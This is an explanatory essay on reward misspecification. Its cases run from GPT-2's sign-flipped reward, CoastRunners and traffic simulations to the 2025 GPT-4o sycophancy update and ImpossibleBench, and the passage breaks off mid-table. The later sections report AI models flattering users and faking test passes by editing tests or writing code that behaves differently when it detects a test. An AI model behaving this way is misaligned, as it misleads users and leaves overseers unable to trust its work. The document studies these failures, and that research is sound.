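We can work out which model would score best on R. Suppose one continuation currently has a higher R than another. The model gains by writing the first more often and the second less often. But as the first becomes more common its charge goes up, which lowers its R, while the R of the second rises. The gains run out when every continuation has the same R. Setting R equal to a constant and solving for π gives

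π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, divide each value by the sum of them all.

So the best model multiplies the probability that the starting model gives each text by a factor that grows with the text's score. Text that the starting model would never write stays at zero, and text that it would write very rarely needs an enormous factor to become common. Korbak and colleagues describe this as updating a prior belief (the starting model) on evidence (the reward). The trained model stays fluent because the starting model already writes grammatically, so the reward doesn't have to measure grammar.

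Real training only approximates this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward on the Amazon-review task and found that the model was still significantly below it after two million continuations. Longer training closed most of the gap.

### What happens when a sign flips

If a bug reverses the sign of the whole of R, the model maximises

−R = −r + β · log( π / ρ )

The penalty for drifting from ordinary English has become a reward that keeps growing the further the model drifts. The model's best strategy is to put all its probability on text that the starting model would almost never write.

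This bonus can be huge. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the continuations in this task were 24 tokens long. That makes about 10^113 possible continuations, nearly all of them nonsense. If the starting model gives one of them a probability of 1 in 10^113 and the trained model always writes it, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is about 260. With a β of 0.5, the bonus is 130 points. The reward model's scores had a standard deviation of only 1 on the starting model's own text. The bonus would far outweigh those scores, and the model would write gibberish whatever the labelers preferred.

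Automatic adjustment of β could make this worse. In the cheerful-writing runs, Ziegler and colleagues had the program raise β by up to 2% at a time when the model drifted further than a set target, to pull it back. With the penalty reversed, a higher β rewards drift more strongly, so each increase would push the model further away.

If the bug reverses only *r* and leaves the penalty alone, the optimum becomes

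π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( −r(x, y) / β )

The factor is now largest for the text with the worst scores, but it still multiplies ρ. The model therefore writes the text that labelers would rate lowest among the things a fluent writer might plausibly write, which matches what OpenAI found.

The published explanation is a little confusing. Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text", but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. If each term changed sign once, the result would be the −R above, and the model should have produced gibberish. Most likely, "the reward" means the whole of R, and the penalty inside it changed sign as well. The code would then have computed r + β·log(π/ρ) and reversed the total, giving −r − β·log(π/ρ). The penalty would have changed sign twice, so only *r* would have ended up reversed.

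This is a reconstruction, since neither of OpenAI's accounts includes the faulty code. The script of an explanatory video, *the true story of how gpt 2 became maximally lewd*, gives the same reading and suggests that somebody deleted a single minus sign from a variable that both calculations used. The reconstruction also explains the remark about incoherent text, which is true of reversing R but not of reversing *r* alone.

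It is easy to get a sign wrong in this formula. Engineers at the AI company Hugging Face later rebuilt OpenAI's training code and described the work in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). Its worked example adds β times the log ratio to the score instead of subtracting it. Code that followed the example literally would reward the model for drifting. The error is presumably only in the explanation, because the rebuilt code closely matched OpenAI's learning curves on the writing tasks.

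### A toy example

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose there are only four possible continuations and β is 0.5. The last two columns show the starting probability multiplied by each formula's factor.

| Continuation | ρ | r | ρ · exp(r/β) | ρ · exp(−r/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.30 | +2 | 16.4 | 0.0055 |
| Dull | 0.699 | 0 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Explicit | 0.001 | −5 | 0.00000005 | 22.0 |
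| Gibberish | 0.000000001 | −6 | almost 0 | 0.00016 |
| Total | 1 | | 17.1 | 22.7 |

As intended, the model writes the cheerful continuation 16.4 / 17.1 of the time, or about 96%. Nearly all the rest is dull.

With *r* reversed, the probability of the explicit continuation rises from one in a thousand to 22.0 / 22.7, or about 97%. Gibberish has an even worse score, so its factor is larger, about 163,000 compared with 22,000. But its probability started at one in a billion, so it rises to only about seven in a million.

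If *r* is reversed and there is no penalty, the model maximises only −*r*, so the starting probabilities no longer matter. Gibberish scores 6 and the explicit text scores 5, so the model produces gibberish.

Gibberish also gets the highest reward if the whole of R is reversed. A model that always writes it gets 6 points for the bad score plus about 10.4 for drifting, while one that always writes the explicit text gets 5 plus about 3.5. Reversing only the penalty and leaving *r* correct still gives gibberish the highest reward, even though it has the worst score of the four.

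Three of the four faulty versions make the model produce gibberish, and one redirects it toward a wrong goal. We can't infer from this how often real sign errors have each effect, because we have no evidence that programmers make these four mistakes equally often.

The redirection also depends on β. With *r* reversed, the model produces fluent, mostly explicit text only if β is between about 0.07 and 0.76. Below that range, gibberish is more common than the explicit text because the penalty is too weak to keep the model's English fluent. Above it, the dull continuation is more common than the explicit one because the penalty is too strong for the reward to change much.

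Ziegler and colleagues deliberately aimed for the equivalent middle range, since a working system needs it too. In their cheerful-writing runs, they adjusted β until the average log ratio was 10. At that ratio, a model can switch entirely to a kind of text that the starting model writes only once in about 22,000 attempts. If the faulty run used a similar setting, the model may well have been able to switch to explicit passages, but random strings of tokens were far too improbable under the starting model.

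The toy example is unrealistic in an important way because its reward model correctly gives gibberish a terrible score, whereas the one trained on Amazon reviews gave it a nearly perfect score. In practice, a model trained without a penalty ends up producing whatever text the reward model scores most inaccurately, with or without a sign error.

### Why the labelers could not correct it

The sign error was a coding mistake, but it acted as a specification error because it was in the code that calculated the reward. The rest of the system worked. The labelers followed their instructions, the reward model learned what they disliked, the penalty probably kept the model's English intact, and the algorithm was good at maximising the reward it received.

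The suggestion of an Andon cord implies that labelers were reading the model's output while it trained. If so, their disapproval made matters worse. Each time they passed over an explicit continuation, the reward model learned more precisely which text to score low. Because the reversed sign turned those low scores into high ones, more careful labeling would have made the model's output more thoroughly explicit.

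A graph of the quantity being maximised would not have revealed the error either, because it would have climbed as it does in a healthy run. But the failure was obvious to anyone who read a sample, and the run could be stopped. This differs from the hypothetical case of an AI that behaves well until it has the power to misbehave.

### Other errors in the same project

The same project also had more familiar errors, bugs that broke training. For some tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used online data collection, in which labelers rated fresh output throughout the training run. One system had to collect ratings, retrain the reward model and train GPT-2 at the same time. They write that a bug in any of the three "would break the entire training process", and that they could often find the fault only by switching temporarily to a simpler setup. They don't describe or count these bugs.

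Another error came from the labelers. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and posts from the discussion site Reddit, using 60,000 ratings for each. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The trained models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". They copied 98% of the sentences in their news summaries, and 71% of those in their Reddit summaries, whole from the source text.

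Copying has an advantage in accuracy. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model for statements the article did not support. The copying model produced 29 accurate summaries, compared with 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries and 6 for the original GPT-2. The model trained on human-written summaries often paraphrased badly, for example by swapping names from the article.

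But accuracy doesn't fully explain why labelers liked the copies. They preferred the copying model's news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, although the researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. Labelers also preferred the first three sentences of each article to the trained model's summaries, by 60% to 40%. OpenAI concludes that labelers wanted to work fast and had adopted the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is much quicker than judging whether it is a good summary.

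The model retained some skill. It began a summary with the first three words of the news article 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The original GPT-2 also avoided such openings, so this doesn't show that the reward taught the model where to copy from.

The copying model falls between degraded and redirected. It very consistently copied text, which its makers had not asked for, but accurate extracts were a large part of what they wanted. Its training target was slightly wrong rather than reversed, and its output was slightly wrong as well.

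Better supervision of the labelers seems to have helped. In OpenAI's follow-up project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers choosing between two summaries agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The copying may also be a fragile result. When Hugging Face engineers tried a summarising run with OpenAI's code, the reward went up, but they found the copying hard to reproduce and describe the training as brittle.

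A third error shows that a mistake in the target can stop a system from learning. OpenAI's code gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place, as a crude way to get complete sentences. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* later used the code to train a model that writes tunes in ABC, a text notation for music. Most ABC tunes contain no full stops, so every sample scored −1 and training was impossible.

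This follows from the formula for the optimum. If *r* is the same for every continuation, exp(r/β) is also the same and cancels out, so the optimal π equals ρ, the model that training started with. A reversed reward contains as much information about people's preferences as a correct one, while a constant reward contains none.

### What one incident can show

The GPT-2 incident shows that an ordinary coding mistake can redirect a trained system without damaging its skills. It is also an exception to Garfinkel's picture of goals and capabilities developing together. GPT-2 learned to write by predicting text before OpenAI gave it the aim of being cheerful, so it already had the skill when that aim went wrong.

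That order matters. In a forum discussion of the incident, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one commenter writes that reversing the objective of a system that starts with no knowledge would most likely leave it unable to learn at all, "as has happened the many times I've done this myself". This is one person's recollection, but it makes sense, because a system that has to learn its skills from the reward won't learn them if the reward punishes every sign of them.

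Another commenter argues that reversing the reward of a future AI programmer would make it produce garbage code, which is mostly harmless. That is right if there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the AI would write plausible code of whatever kind its raters disliked most. If that were code that fails to run, the AI would write it skilfully. Whether a reversed system is dangerous therefore depends on what its raters score lowest. GPT-2's raters followed a labelling guide for cheerful fiction, so the output that Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad" was bad only by that guide's standards.

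The incident doesn't show how often design errors redirect capability instead of destroying it. Ziegler and colleagues reported the bug because it was remarkable that the result was not gibberish. They had no reason to write up every bug that did produce gibberish or stopped a run, so the published record doesn't reveal how many of those there were. Their only hint about frequency is the remark that a flipped reward "usually" produces incoherent text, which suggests that breakage is more common.

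A reversed reward is also an extreme error, because it ranks every pair of texts the wrong way round. Most reward models get only some pairs wrong, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some of these mistakes do harm, while others make no difference or even help the language model learn. Later language models have found ways to score well on rewards that were flawed but had no sign error.

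The effect of a similar bug today would depend on the training method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the KL penalty as typical when developers train a language model on human preferences. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) notes that some developers have argued for dropping the penalty when training models to reason step by step, but it keeps the penalty because it makes learning more stable. Without the penalty, a reversed reward is more likely to ruin the model's language. Mistakes in the penalty itself can also be destructive. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), some ways of calculating it skew the updates to the model, which can make training unstable or cause it to collapse.

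## Wrong rewards in a boat race and a traffic simulation

GPT-2 could already write when its reward went wrong, but many reinforcement-learning agents start with no skills and have to learn everything from the reward. Even a wrong reward can teach these agents something useful. The best-known evidence is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained in 2016.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the points as the reward because it assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

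The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing after it knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timing its movements to hit all three just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

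So the agent learned to steer, repeat a path and time its arrival at each target. It showed no sign of having learned to follow the course, avoid collisions or finish. Unlike GPT-2, it had no earlier skill for the error to redirect, and the skills it learned in training served the wrong outcome from the start.

The environment also contributed to the circling. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the agent would probably not have circled forever if the track had had no lagoon. For example, suppose a full race takes two minutes and passes 60 targets, while the lagoon has three targets that reappear every four seconds. Two minutes of circling then hits 90 targets. If the targets never reappeared, circling would hit only three in total, and racing would score far higher.

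DeepMind (2020) classifies the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps toward the real objective. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they are "potential-based", meaning that every position has a fixed value and the agent receives the difference when it moves. Driving from a position worth 5 to one worth 8 earns 3, and driving back loses 3, so a full circle earns nothing in total, ignoring any discount for later rewards.

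Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem, and OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. That fits Garfinkel's picture of engineers who watch trials and keep changing the reward, but not the further idea that an agent with a bad reward will stay incompetent in the meantime.

### Nine wrong rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the problem more systematically. They trained agents on a proxy reward, then scored them on a "true" reward that represented what the makers wanted. They used four simulations:

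- **Traffic.** The agent controls a few cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. The makers want short commutes and gentle acceleration.
- **COVID.** The agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions, on a five-step scale, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The makers want to balance health, the economy and political cost.
- **Riverraid.** The agent flies a plane over a river in an Atari game.
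- **Glucose.** Every five minutes, the agent decides how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.

Some of the nine proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured a different quantity from the one the makers cared about, or measured the right quantity in only part of the system.

| Simulation | Error in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
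| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too small a penalty for jerky movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No |
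| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, so this fraction is not an estimate of how often real reward errors do harm.

In the glucose case, which reward is wrong depends on whose goal we start from. Pan and colleagues treat the patient's health as the "wrong" reward, which may look backwards, because they take the position of a poor patient who wants the cheapest treatment overall. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Larger networks kept the patient safer but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more. Later studies swapped the two rewards, using health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

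Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability in four ways:

1. **Model size.** They changed the number of weights by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the simulation. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward.
2. **Training steps.** In Riverraid, both rewards rose at first, but with longer training the true reward fell.
3. **Precision of action.** In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
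4. **Quality of observation.** In the COVID simulation, they tested more of the population at random, which gave the agent a better picture of infections. The proxy reward was similar and the true reward slightly lower.

The Riverraid result came from the proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement, which the table lists as harmless. That proxy seems to be harmless only when model size is varied. The tests of precision and observation are weaker evidence than the other two tests, because the agents didn't become noticeably better at earning the proxy reward.

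### How stopped cars raise the average speed

In the most striking traffic case, the makers want to minimise the average commute time but reward the agent for the average speed of all cars. The two sound almost equivalent. The difference appears where an on-ramp joins a highway:

1. The agent controls cars that are about to join the highway. It receives the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly in front and behind, and it sets how hard each controlled car accelerates or brakes.
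2. When a controlled car merges, the highway cars behind it have to slow down a little.
3. Smaller networks merge anyway, so everyone gets through.
4. Larger networks stop the controlled car on the ramp, which also blocks the cars behind it.
5. The highway cars no longer have to brake. There are many more of them than there are cars on the ramp, so the average speed rises even though the stopped cars count as zero.
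6. The people on the ramp never arrive, and the average commute time keeps growing.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and two on the ramp (these numbers are invented). If the two merge, all 22 travel at 24 metres per second. If they stop on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 30, and the average over all 22 rises to 27.3, which increases the proxy reward. But a three-kilometre trip that took everyone 125 seconds now takes 100 seconds for 20 cars, while the other two are still waiting after an hour. Even if we count only that hour for the two waiting cars, the average trip time is already 418 seconds.

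A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own small share, however long it waits, but every second of waiting adds to the average commute time.

When the COVID agent's reward left out political cost, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger network did well on health and the economy. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules with few visible infections might cause public unrest.

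### Sudden drops in the true reward

Four of the five harmful proxies led to what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Past a certain level of capability, the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour and its true reward falls sharply. Someone who extended the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

For five tasks, one of the researchers labelled trained networks as acceptable or problematic, leaving out unclear cases. Of the 23 networks trained on average speed at the merge, 7 were problematic, as were 38 of the 74 networks across all five tasks. The researchers then tried to detect the problematic networks automatically by comparing each network's choices with those of a small, trusted network. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random problematic network as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score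 50%. The scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reran three of the simulations and reported how much damage the wrong rewards did. Their baseline agents imitated ordinary behaviour, such as human driving or real governments' COVID policies. The table shows the median true reward over five runs; numbers closer to zero are better.

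| Simulation | Baseline | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In the traffic simulation, training on average speed produced a result about 25 times worse than imitating human drivers. The agents started as copies of the baseline that imitated human drivers, so they could already drive in a human-like way before training on average speed led them to block the ramp. In that respect they resemble GPT-2 more than the CoastRunners boat.

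Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalizing the agent for drifting from the baseline, the same idea as the KL penalty in OpenAI's project. With one type of penalty at a strength of 0.0001, the traffic agent's true reward was −1.29 thousand, better than the baseline even though the proxy was still wrong. With a weaker penalty of 0.00004, it was −50.84 thousand. With another type, the median at one strength was also good, at −1.35 thousand, but the standard deviation was about 30 thousand, which suggests that a minority of the five runs ended with a blocked ramp.

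These jumps came from weakening a penalty rather than enlarging a network, so they don't exactly replicate Pan and colleagues' thresholds, but they do support the idea that the change is abrupt. A likely reason is that a car either merges or blocks the ramp, and a compromise would earn less than either.

Pan and colleagues found that most of the proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, even in agents that had learned to exploit the difference between the two. Average speed at the merge was the exception, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that high speeds and short commutes do go together as long as the cars drive like humans. Training breaks this correlation by leading the agent into situations that human drivers almost never create, such as stopping on a ramp indefinitely.

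Laidlaw and colleagues count a case as reward hacking only if the proxy correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour and optimising the proxy yields less true reward than ordinary behaviour would. GPT-2's reversed reward wouldn't qualify, because it was never a reasonable proxy.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, reproduced the blocked ramp and then tried to repair the reward. They argue that most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high in certain situations, so correcting those few situations may be enough. Their method compares the agent's behaviour with a reference agent's and lowers the reward where the comparison shows it was too high. In all four of their simulations, agents trained on the repaired rewards did better than the reference agent. But the "human"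 judgments used in the comparisons came from a program that used the true reward, which real designers can't write down.

Evidence from language models is mixed on the broader claim that more capable agents exploit their rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger coding models game their tests less, though none stops entirely, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) links reinforcement learning to much more gaming on identical tasks. Language models may differ from Pan and colleagues' agents because those agents learned only from the proxy, whereas language models are also trained on a great deal of text about what people usually want.

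### Why a wrong reward can still teach skill

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it earns more reward than usual, regardless of why the designers chose that reward. When the CoastRunners boat happened to turn in a way that hit one more target, training made that turn more likely. A mistake in the reward changes which results training favors, but training still makes the agent better at achieving them.

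This builds a skill only if the agent encounters differences in reward that it can learn from and needs the skill to earn a high reward.

Agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II met both conditions. Dharna and colleagues report that their makers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields. Some enemies' shields regrow, so the agents learned to damage the shields, wait for them to regrow, and damage them again. The agents had to fight well enough to do damage, and then spare enemies they could have destroyed.

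A robot from a 2017 experiment failed the second condition. It was supposed to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts from single-camera video. It learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping, so it earned approval without learning the fine motor skills its makers wanted. They fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

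### Rewards that teach nothing

A reward can match the intended goal exactly and still be useless for training. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but an untrained agent almost never does it, so it would get the same reward for everything it tried. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

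Surprisingly, the wrong reward produced an agent that played skilfully, though for the wrong outcome, while the correct reward would have left it unable to play. Designers often choose a proxy because the correct reward wouldn't teach the skill, so the rewards that do teach a skill will tend to include many that are slightly wrong.

The failure to learn can also sustain itself. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that moves the atoms of a simulated crystal toward a stable arrangement. If the agent received only zero rewards early in training, its networks predicted the same value for every action. The algorithm then had no basis for changing the agent's behavior, so the agent got stuck with a poor strategy. The tune-writing model that scored −1 for every sample had the same problem.

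Loopholes can also be too rare to learn. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on rewards with known biases. In two settings the model never exploited the bias, probably because it so rarely produced the kind of text the bias favoured. A wrong reward can therefore do no harm for a long time because the agent hasn't come across the mistake.

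Random noise in the reward tends to degrade an agent rather than redirect it, as long as the noise favours no particular outcome. Suppose one action earns 1 point more than another on average, but noise with a standard deviation of 10 hides the difference. After 800 tries of each action, the uncertainty in the measured difference is 10 × √(2/800), or 0.5, so the better action is only just detectable. With less data, the agent will often learn the wrong one. If the reward is only noise, no action is better than any other and there is no skill to learn. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) found that standard methods got steadily less safe as the noise in simulated human ratings rose from 10% to 30%.

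### Agents that stand still or end the episode

Some wrong rewards are easy to learn from, but the agent scores highest by doing nothing or quitting. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step and gets 10 for reaching a door 15 steps away. Walking to the door scores −5. Falling over on the first step ends the episode at −1, so a good algorithm will teach the robot to fall over.

This happens in practice when agents learn by imitation from a reward that a second network infers from examples. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that when this reward was always positive, agents stalled until time ran out and never learned the task. When it was always negative, they ended episodes sooner but succeeded less often in tasks that could end in more than one way. *DERAIL* (2020), which presents a set of simple diagnostic tasks, points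 out that such a bias can also make an agent look better than it is if the task happens to reward finishing early or lasting longer.

Pan and colleagues accidentally produced idle agents in Riverraid, where one of their proxies rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks usually did better on this reward and also scored more points in the game, so the proxy did no harm. But some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of a level while the game's clock keeps running, so the plane can't crash and has nothing to shoot.

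An agent like this is hard to tell apart from one that failed to learn if you see only its behavior. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool for students, gives an example small enough to work out exactly. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. The goal is eight steps from the start and adds 10 points, while the nearest pit is four steps away and normally subtracts 10. Reaching either one ends the episode. Every other step subtracts 0.1 points, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%.

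Jueng then changed the pit's reward to +5. In ten out of ten runs, the agent learned to walk into a pit. It looks like a clear case of reward hacking, and Jueng at first took it for one. But the values, seen from the start, are

goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38

pit: 5 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.00

The goal is still worth more under the altered reward. The agent kept falling into the nearby pit before it could find the goal, so it failed to learn the behaviour that would earn the most reward. When Jueng raised the pit's reward to +20, the pit was worth 16.86, and the same behaviour became optimal under a reward that was itself wrong. The pit becomes worth more than the goal when its reward rises above 7.774.

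Comparing the agent's behaviour with the best possible behaviour settles the question here, but nobody can calculate the best behaviour for a large system. A practical substitute is to change the situation so that idling no longer earns the most reward. The agent had the skill all along if it then promptly does something useful, but not if it has to learn everything from the beginning.

The second result seems more likely for most idle and self-ending agents, because their training never rewarded any other skill. It would then be misleading to call them redirected, because although the training algorithm optimized well for the wrong goal, the agent it produced can't do much, like the version of GPT-2 that repeated a string of cheerful words. Developers will usually notice such an agent quickly, and it has few abilities that anyone could misuse.

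The car on the ramp is close to this borderline. Only the larger networks learned that stopping increases the reward, but a car with a dead engine would block the ramp just as well. We don't know whether the network could still merge if its reward changed. The boat in the lagoon and the COVID agent are stronger evidence that a wrong reward can produce real capability, because both had to keep acting skilfully to get their reward.

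## Flattery and gamed tests in language models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT then used. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert quotes a conversation in which a user felt like both "god" and a "prophet" and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

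Nobody had reversed a sign this time. OpenAI had added a reward that was right more often than not.

### How a useful signal tipped the balance

OpenAI first trains a model to predict text and imitate good answers. It then adjusts the model through reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

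The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users tend to favour answers that agree with them, much as OpenAI's labelers in 2019 favoured copied summaries. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

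An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 3 on thumbs feedback, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If thumbs feedback makes up a share *w* of the total weight, the honest answer's total is 8 − 5*w* and the flattering one's is 5 + 4*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* is above one third. If *w* starts at zero, two changes that each add 20 percentage points would be harmless separately, but together they bring it to 40%, and training starts to favour flattery.

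OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Lambert goes further and writes that the new signal overpowered the primary ones. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to move. All three accounts describe a specification error.

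### Why the tests looked good

Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly named flattery, and OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for flattery before release. OpenAI trusted the users over the experts and launched the update.

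The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test and the new reward relied on the same proxy. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well on the test.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

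OpenAI did not publish before-and-after scores for the model's other abilities, but the good results on its offline tests suggest that the model kept its skills in mathematics and coding. If the change to the system prompt reduced the flattery as OpenAI intended, the model could also still write balanced answers, because new instructions can't restore a lost skill. The update probably redirected the model in part. It still did most of its work, but it also pursued approval at the expense of honest advice.

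Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. In over-optimization, the model really does get better at the proxy, even on new examples, while the thing that the makers wanted gets worse. Lambert describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that measured this:

1. A reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for human judgment and labelled pairs of answers.
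2. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, learned from those labels.
3. Reinforcement learning trained a language model to please one of the smaller models.
4. The smaller model's score kept climbing. The large model's score climbed at first, then fell.

Increasing the size of the smaller reward model made the fall later and gentler. So a slightly wrong reward can improve a language model for a while before making it worse, as happened to the Riverraid agents.

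Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the failure in these models "rarely looks like total task collapse". But collapse does happen. Lambert's examples of over-optimized output include a model that repeatedly wrote the word "JavaScript", though developers are unlikely to release a model like that.

### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

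Programmers check code by running it on inputs with known answers. These tests are a convenient way to reward a coding model, which might get 1 point if every test passes and 0 if any fails. But the model also gets the point if it fakes the passes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on its research-engineering tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts one of these cases, in which a model tampered with the clock that the scoring system relied on. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes a separate set of small experiments in which o3 cheated more than the other models tested, often after being told not to.

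In reports like these, somebody has to judge whether a solution is a cheat. Zhong and colleagues avoided that by making tasks that have no honest solution:

1. They took 103 hard programming puzzles from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from another called SWE-bench.
2. A language model altered the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected answer, so that a test might demand 5 where the task implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added a second that demanded a different answer.
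3. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran both the known correct solution and the unrepaired program. They removed any task that either one could pass.
4. They told each agent to follow the written task and leave the tests alone. If a test contradicted the task, the agent should stop and explain the problem. The agent could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times.

An agent that does what its makers want therefore scores 0%, and every pass is a cheat. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the rates were:

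| Model | Tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

Cheating was much rarer on the simpler LiveCodeBench puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others instead wrote code that behaved differently when it detected a test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

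Editing a test takes little skill. The other methods take more, because the agent has to pass an impossible test without failing the others. An agent that had lost the ability to program would score zero here, as would an honest one.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at some suspicious solutions to the original, solvable SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench tasks, and found that most were cheats too. This helps address the fair objection that impossible tasks are artificial and that an agent might behave perfectly well on tasks it can solve.

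### Did the models know what was wanted?

A faked pass could come from confusion. For example, a model might mistake the altered test for a correction to the task and try to follow it. We need evidence that the model could identify what its user wanted and did something else before we call it redirected.

Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions and the agent's options. In the table, both tests use conflicting tasks.

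| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, loose instructions | over 85% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
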